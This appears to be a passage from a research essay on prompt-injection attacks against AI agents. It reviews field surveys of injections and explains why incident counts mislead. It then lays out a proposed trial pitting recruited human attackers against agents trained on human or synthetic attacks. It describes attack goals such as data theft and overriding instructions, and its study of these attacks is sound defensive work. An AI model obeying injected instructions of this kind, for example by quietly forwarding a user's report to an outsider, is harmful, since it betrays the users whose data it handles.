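The goals of recorded attacks seem to differ greatly from those developers train and test against. ARLAS, for example, trained only against theft of private information, and the tests of Gemini 2.5 focused on it too, but Khodayari and colleagues found just 13 attempts to steal data among 15,387 injections. Developers are probably still right to focus on theft, because one stolen password can do more harm than thousands of ruined summaries.

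The two figures for placement differ partly because the survey teams searched in different places. More than half of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. An agent that reads only the page's text would not see them. Counting them as attacks on browser agents would exaggerate both the number of attacks and the agents' resistance.

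For chatbots, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, since most users aren't attackers, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. According to the paper, testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and its authors knew of none.

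The surveys also can't be used to reliably estimate how often real attackers use strategies missing from the training data. Of the 363 templates that Khodayari and colleagues found, 144 appeared only once. By the Turing–Good method, this means that the next injection found by the same search has about a 0.9% chance of using a new template. The estimate doesn't cover injections the search would miss. A search for orders to ignore earlier instructions will mostly find attacks that override the task, and it may miss a convincing bug report that uses none of the listed phrases. BrowseSafe++ has a similar bias because it started with pages that existing detectors had flagged.

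Not all field attacks are written by people. Google found an elaborate promotional injection that an automated marketing tool had apparently generated. Automated attacks will make it harder to use field records to test robustness to human attackers, especially as criminals automate more of their work.

### Why incident counts mislead

Suppose a developer trains an agent on new attacks and recorded incidents fall by half. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

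incidents = N × ASR × d

where N is the number of attempts that reach the agent and d is the share of successful attacks that somebody notices. Better training should lower the ASR, but the other two terms can change at the same time.

Attackers choose weak targets, so the number of attempts against an agent may fall because a competitor's agent has become easier to attack. Attempts can also rise as more people learn the technique. If training cut the attack success rate by a quarter while attempts grew by 32%, the growth rate Google found for malicious injections, the number of incidents would hardly change even though the training had worked.

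People probably notice only a small share of the most dangerous attacks. Users soon spot an assistant that answers in random numbers, but they are much less likely to notice one that finishes a report and also sends a copy to someone else. If training stops mainly the obvious attacks, recorded incidents can fall sharply while most of the serious attacks continue.

Even a real fall in the ASR may have another cause. Developers often improve filters, permissions and the underlying model in the same update, as OpenAI did when it released a newly trained model for Atlas alongside stronger safeguards. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) also describes attacks that keep evolving, so conditions before and after an update are unlikely to match.

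Better logs would help with the first two problems. For every suspected injection, including those that failed, a developer could record the text the agent read, its source, the tool calls that followed, the model version and the active safeguards. The logs would then show how many attacks were attempted as well as how many succeeded. Reviewers could also check a random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how many attacks the detectors miss. Such logs contain private emails and documents, so the developer would need strict limits on who can read them and how long they are kept.

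A staged rollout, in which some users receive an update before others, could separate the effect of training from changes in the attacks. The developer would randomly assign users to the old or new model during the same weeks, so that both groups face roughly the same attackers, and keep every other safeguard the same. Assigning whole accounts would be better than assigning single sessions, because a malicious instruction saved in memory can affect later sessions. A difference between the groups could be attributed to the attack data only if the two models' training were otherwise identical.

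Such a comparison needs many attacks. If 0.5% of injections succeed against the old model and training halves that rate, each group must encounter about 9,400 injections for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. BrowseSafe++ identified about 1,050 pages with injections per week, so an agent that encountered them at that rate would need about 18 weeks to supply both groups. It would probably take longer, because many injections are copies of one another and don't provide independent evidence.

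## What a decisive study would look like

A trial with recruited attackers avoids most of the problems of field records, because the researchers decide who attacks which agent and can log every attempt. In OpenAI's bounty test, people attacked the same model before and after training on synthetic data, but the test included no version trained only on human-written attacks. A decisive study would add that version and test agents instead of a chatbot.

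### Seven versions of one agent

The researchers train seven copies of one agent that differ only in their attack data.

| Version | Attack data |
|---|---|
| Untrained | None, only clean tasks |
| Human | 2,000 successful injections written by people |
| Synthetic, equal number | 2,000 successful injections from a generator |
| Synthetic, equal cost | As many synthetic injections as the human set's budget buys |
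| Multiplied | 1,000 human injections, with the other half of the budget spent on a model's variations of them |
| Low diversity | 2,000 synthetic injections that use five strategies |
| High diversity | 2,000 synthetic injections spread evenly over every strategy the generator found |

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, prize money came to $4.60 per successful attack. At that rate, the human set costs $9,200, which would buy 92,000 synthetic injections at an assumed ten cents each. The synthetic price depends heavily on who pays to train the generator. Training one as expensive as GPT-Red would use up the budget before it produced any injections, unless the cost were spread across many agents. The researchers should therefore report results with and without the cost of training the generator.

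The study should keep the base model, training method, number of updates and clean tasks the same across training sets. With a fixed number of updates, the agent sees each injection less often in a set of 92,000 than in a set of 2,000, but if updates increased with set size, the larger set would also give the agent more training. The low-diversity and high-diversity sets should come from the same pool of injections and be matched for how often they succeed against the untrained agent. Otherwise, a difference in attack strength could look like an effect of diversity.

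This design tests fixed sets of attacks, which may put synthetic data at a disadvantage because a generator can adapt to a changing defender far more easily than people can. A second round of data collection would help. People and the generator would each attack the agent trained on their own first set, and each agent would then continue training on the new attacks found against it.

### Recruiting attackers and hiding the versions

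Once training ends, the researchers freeze all seven agents and recruit attackers who have seen none of the training data. They could recruit the way Gray Swan does for its contests, which it has held repeatedly since late 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company now also runs a three-week bounty on production agents. The people who wrote the human training set should come from a different pool than the attackers, so that the human version doesn't get an unfair advantage.

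Each attacker gets one version at random and doesn't know which. Contests already do part of this. Dziemian and colleagues gave every model a different random name for each contestant, but contestants still chose which models to attack. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a filter that removes instructions from what an agent reads. In its human test, experts could switch the filter off, and their attack success rate was 34.37% without it and 2.82% with it. The experts may have used the two settings for different kinds of attempt, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

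Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about any defences, and the protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who knows the defender's policy. The researchers can follow this advice and still hide which version an attacker is facing, if they describe the agent's tools, its standing instructions and all seven kinds of training.

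Every attacker gets 20 attempts, sees the agent's replies and tool calls, and can revise the injection between attempts. After a success, the attacker moves to a new scenario, so nobody can raise the count by repeating an attack that works. All seven groups face the same mix of scenarios.

The study should set participants' pay carefully, because it affects which strategies they try. Nasr and colleagues' contest paid $200 for the shortest successful injection on each challenge and took points off for length, which probably discouraged elaborate attacks. A flat fee plus the same bonus for each scenario broken would be more neutral. People who face the most robust agents will earn fewer bonuses and may give up sooner, so the analysis has to include those who quit.

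### What to measure

The main outcome is ASR per attempt, where an attempt is one run of the agent on one injection. Comparisons of ASR can mislead without a shared definition. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but allowed its own 392 tries at each request and the rival only one.

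Errors in judging success can also create a false difference. If α is the true ASR, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two agents both have a true ASR of 2.5%, and the judge recognises 95% of real successes against each. If it also miscounts 2% of the failures against one agent and none against the other, the measured rates are 4.3% and 2.4%.

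A program that checks for the attacker's tool call should make fewer such errors than a language model that reads the transcript. Nasr and colleagues still found cases where the automatic check failed, and had people decide appeals. Appeals mostly correct errors that hurt the attacker, because attackers don't appeal successes they didn't earn. People should therefore also check a random sample of outcomes from every version, without knowing which version produced them.

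Effort to first success is the number of attempts an attacker needs to succeed once. Some attackers never succeed, and leaving them out makes a robust agent look weak. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 82 queries before their search beat GPT-5 Mini with the PIGuard filter, but that median omits the 51% of scenarios in which 800 queries weren't enough. Over all the scenarios, the median was above 800. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, handles such cases correctly.

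The study has to set the same limit on attackers' effort for every version and report that limit. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of automated attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget.

Measuring benign utility takes more tasks than most studies use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends running both models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. Even so, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 969 questions in the paper's worked example. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks. Under the assumptions of another example in the paper, running each of those tasks ten times would detect only differences of about 11 points or more, so a study could miss a loss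 large enough to matter to users.

### How many attackers

The number of independent attempts needed against each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two ASRs. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 5% from 2.5%, the study needs about 900 attempts per version.

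Attempts by one person aren't independent, because a skilled attacker succeeds repeatedly and a poor one keeps failing. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies n by the design effect

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per attacker and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same attacker. With 20 attempts per attacker and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. This raises the requirement to about 2,600 attempts per version, which takes 131 attackers per version and 917 in all.

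| ASRs to tell apart | Independent attempts per version | Attackers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% and 4.25% | 515 | 75 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 | 131 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 | 978 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 9,400 | 1,360 |

The first and last rows start from the highest and lowest ASRs in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. A study of an agent as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 would need about ten times as many people as the main example, so a moderately vulnerable agent is a much better choice.

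Giving each person more attempts helps little. With 100 attempts each, the study would still need 99 attackers per version, and at a correlation of 0.1 no number of attempts could reduce this below about 90. That correlation is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.2. At 0.2 the study would need 217 attackers per version, so a pilot should estimate the correlation first.

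The simple correction also assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts, which isn't true in an open contest. The 50 most active contestants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues made about 88% of the attempts, or nearly 4,800 each, while the others averaged about 80. A fixed allowance of attempts per person prevents a few enthusiasts from deciding the result.

Seven versions allow 21 pairwise comparisons. If the versions were identical, about one comparison would still look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison, not only the ones a researcher chooses to report. Researchers can keep the correction small by naming a few comparisons in advance. With five comparisons, each version needs about 195 attackers to be sure of reaching the planned power.

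Differences between training runs are harder to deal with. RL-Hammer converged on different strategies in different runs, so two agents trained by the same recipe may differ in robustness. If their ASRs had a standard deviation of one percentage point, a study that used one run per recipe and ignored this variation would find a significant difference between two equally good recipes about 30% of the time, instead of 5%. Recruiting more attackers would increase this error rate, because the study would measure the chance difference between the two agents more precisely. The researchers should repeat each recipe, including the generator's training, perhaps five times, divide the attackers among the resulting agents, and include the variation between runs in the analysis.

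### When nobody succeeds

Some versions may withstand every attempt. If the true ASR is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the ASR is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If a thousand independent attempts all fail, the upper bound is about 0.3%.

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which the same attacks would succeed. In the proposed study, 131 attackers might fail in all 2,620 attempts. Dividing three by 2,620 gives an upper bound of 0.11%, but that treats the attempts as independent. It is safer to divide by the 131 attackers, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar attackers who would succeed within 20 attempts.

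*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which explains the rule for medical trials, also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. For agents, this means checking for damage outside the expected tool call. The bound applies only to people like those who took part.

### Deciding whether an attack is new

Before the test begins, the researchers compile a list of the strategies in all the training sets. Two coders then read each successful attack without knowing which version it beat. They ignore details such as names and account numbers and put the attack in one of four groups:

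- a near copy of a training attack
- a covered strategy in new wording
- a new combination of covered strategies
- a strategy that the training set lacks

A third coder settles disagreements, and the researchers publish how often the first two agreed. Nobody can read 92,000 injections for every comparison, so the coders can use a strategy dictionary like PIPETTE's to find the closest training examples and read only those. People should judge the similarity, since RL-Hammer showed how easily a generator can fool a language model given that task.

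In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, each attempt used about four strategies on average. If a successful attack combines three familiar strategies with a new one, it may have worked without the new one. To check, the researchers can remove each strategy in turn and rerun the attack several times, because many attacks don't work reliably. The attack counts as new only if it stops working without the new strategy.

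A training set with only one example of a strategy among 92,000 hardly covers that strategy. The researchers should set a minimum in advance, perhaps ten examples, and check whether a different minimum changes the conclusion. They should also compare each human attack with all the training sets to show what share of the attacks each set covers.

The researchers should code a random sample of failed attempts in the same way as the successes, because fifty successes with new strategies could come from 100 attempts or from 2,000. The sample lets them estimate *a* and *b* in the earlier formula, the failure rates on covered and uncovered strategies. The untrained version gives the best estimate of *u*, the share of human attempts that use uncovered strategies, because people attacking it have no reason to move towards gaps that training has left.

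### A second wave

An agent may do well at first only because its attackers haven't found its weakness. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when contestants discovered templates that worked widely.

A few weeks after the first wave, the researchers should recruit new attackers and give only half of them a guide to the methods that worked against any of the seven versions. Comparing the two halves separates the effect of the guide from any difference between the people in the two waves. If informed attackers beat the synthetic version almost as often as the untrained one, its training mostly delayed successful attacks. If the protection were durable, they would still beat the synthetic version far less often.

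### What each result would mean

Before the test, the researchers should write down how they will interpret its possible results, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* does for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| People succeed much less often against the synthetic versions than against the untrained one, even with new strategies, and the second wave confirms it | Robustness transfers from synthetic attacks to human ones |
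| People succeed less often with covered strategies but as often as before with new ones | Transfer depends on coverage |
| The generator almost never succeeds, but people succeed as often as against the untrained version | Robustness doesn't transfer |
| High diversity beats low diversity, and 92,000 injections protect no better than 2,000 | Variety matters more than volume |
| High and low diversity protect equally well, and 92,000 injections protect better than 2,000 | Volume matters more than variety |
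| Human data wins at equal number and loses at equal cost | A human-written attack is worth more, but synthetic data is the better purchase |
| The multiplied version is the most robust | Developers should pay people for ideas and use models to expand on them |

None of these interpretations holds if the more robust version also completes many fewer ordinary tasks.

If people succeed in 3% of attempts against both the human-data and synthetic-data versions, the planned sample leaves a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way. The researchers could rule out a large advantage for human data, but they couldn't conclude that the two versions are equivalent.

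### Cheaper tests

A smaller trial could compare only three versions of the agent: one without red-team training, one trained on human attacks and one trained on an equal number of synthetic attacks. With a single planned comparison, it would need 393 attackers, fewer than the 464 in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The trial would leave out diversity and cost but would answer the main question.

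A developer could also enter two versions of one model, identical except for the attack data used in training, in an existing contest. Most models in that contest drew between 130 and 160 contestants, about the number required. The organisers would need to assign contestants to the two versions at random and limit each person's attempts.

As suggested earlier, a developer can test whether a defender has learned a rule by withholding strategies from training, and this requires no recruits. To save training runs, the developer can sort the known strategies into, say, five groups and withhold one group at a time. Similar strategies have to go into the same group, or the agent will have trained on something very close to the strategies it is tested on. The test covers only strategies that somebody has already described.

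The result will also depend on the strength of the automated attacker, because a weak one could make the withheld strategies look harmless. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a baseline attack broke two of 80 scenarios, and a better one broke six with only 25 queries each.

### Cost, secrecy and publication

Training the agents would cost more than paying the attackers. If 917 attackers each worked for two hours at $50 an hour, they would cost about $92,000. Running each of the seven recipes five times would mean training 35 agents, which is feasible with a small open model but probably not with a frontier one. Results from a small model might not apply to a frontier model, since a more capable model may learn the general rule about whose instructions to follow from fewer examples.

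Developers could run the larger version, but they rarely disclose their attack data, and an unfavourable result could embarrass them. A government institute could hold the data and supervise the comparison. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already receives data from the contest, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI also says security evaluations have to keep changing as attackers do, so one trial wouldn't settle the matter permanently.

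Publishing the successful attacks would help criminals, but withholding them would prevent others from checking the coders' judgements. Dziemian and colleagues released their test environment, gave the full data to the British and American institutes, and offered to run the complete benchmark for others. The proposed study could do the same and also publish its list of strategies, the result of every attempt and general descriptions of the new attacks. Approved researchers could then recode a sample of the original texts.

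The second wave carries its own risk because hundreds of people learn working attack methods from it. Affected developers should get the attacks first, with time to respond, though some methods will probably leak anyway.
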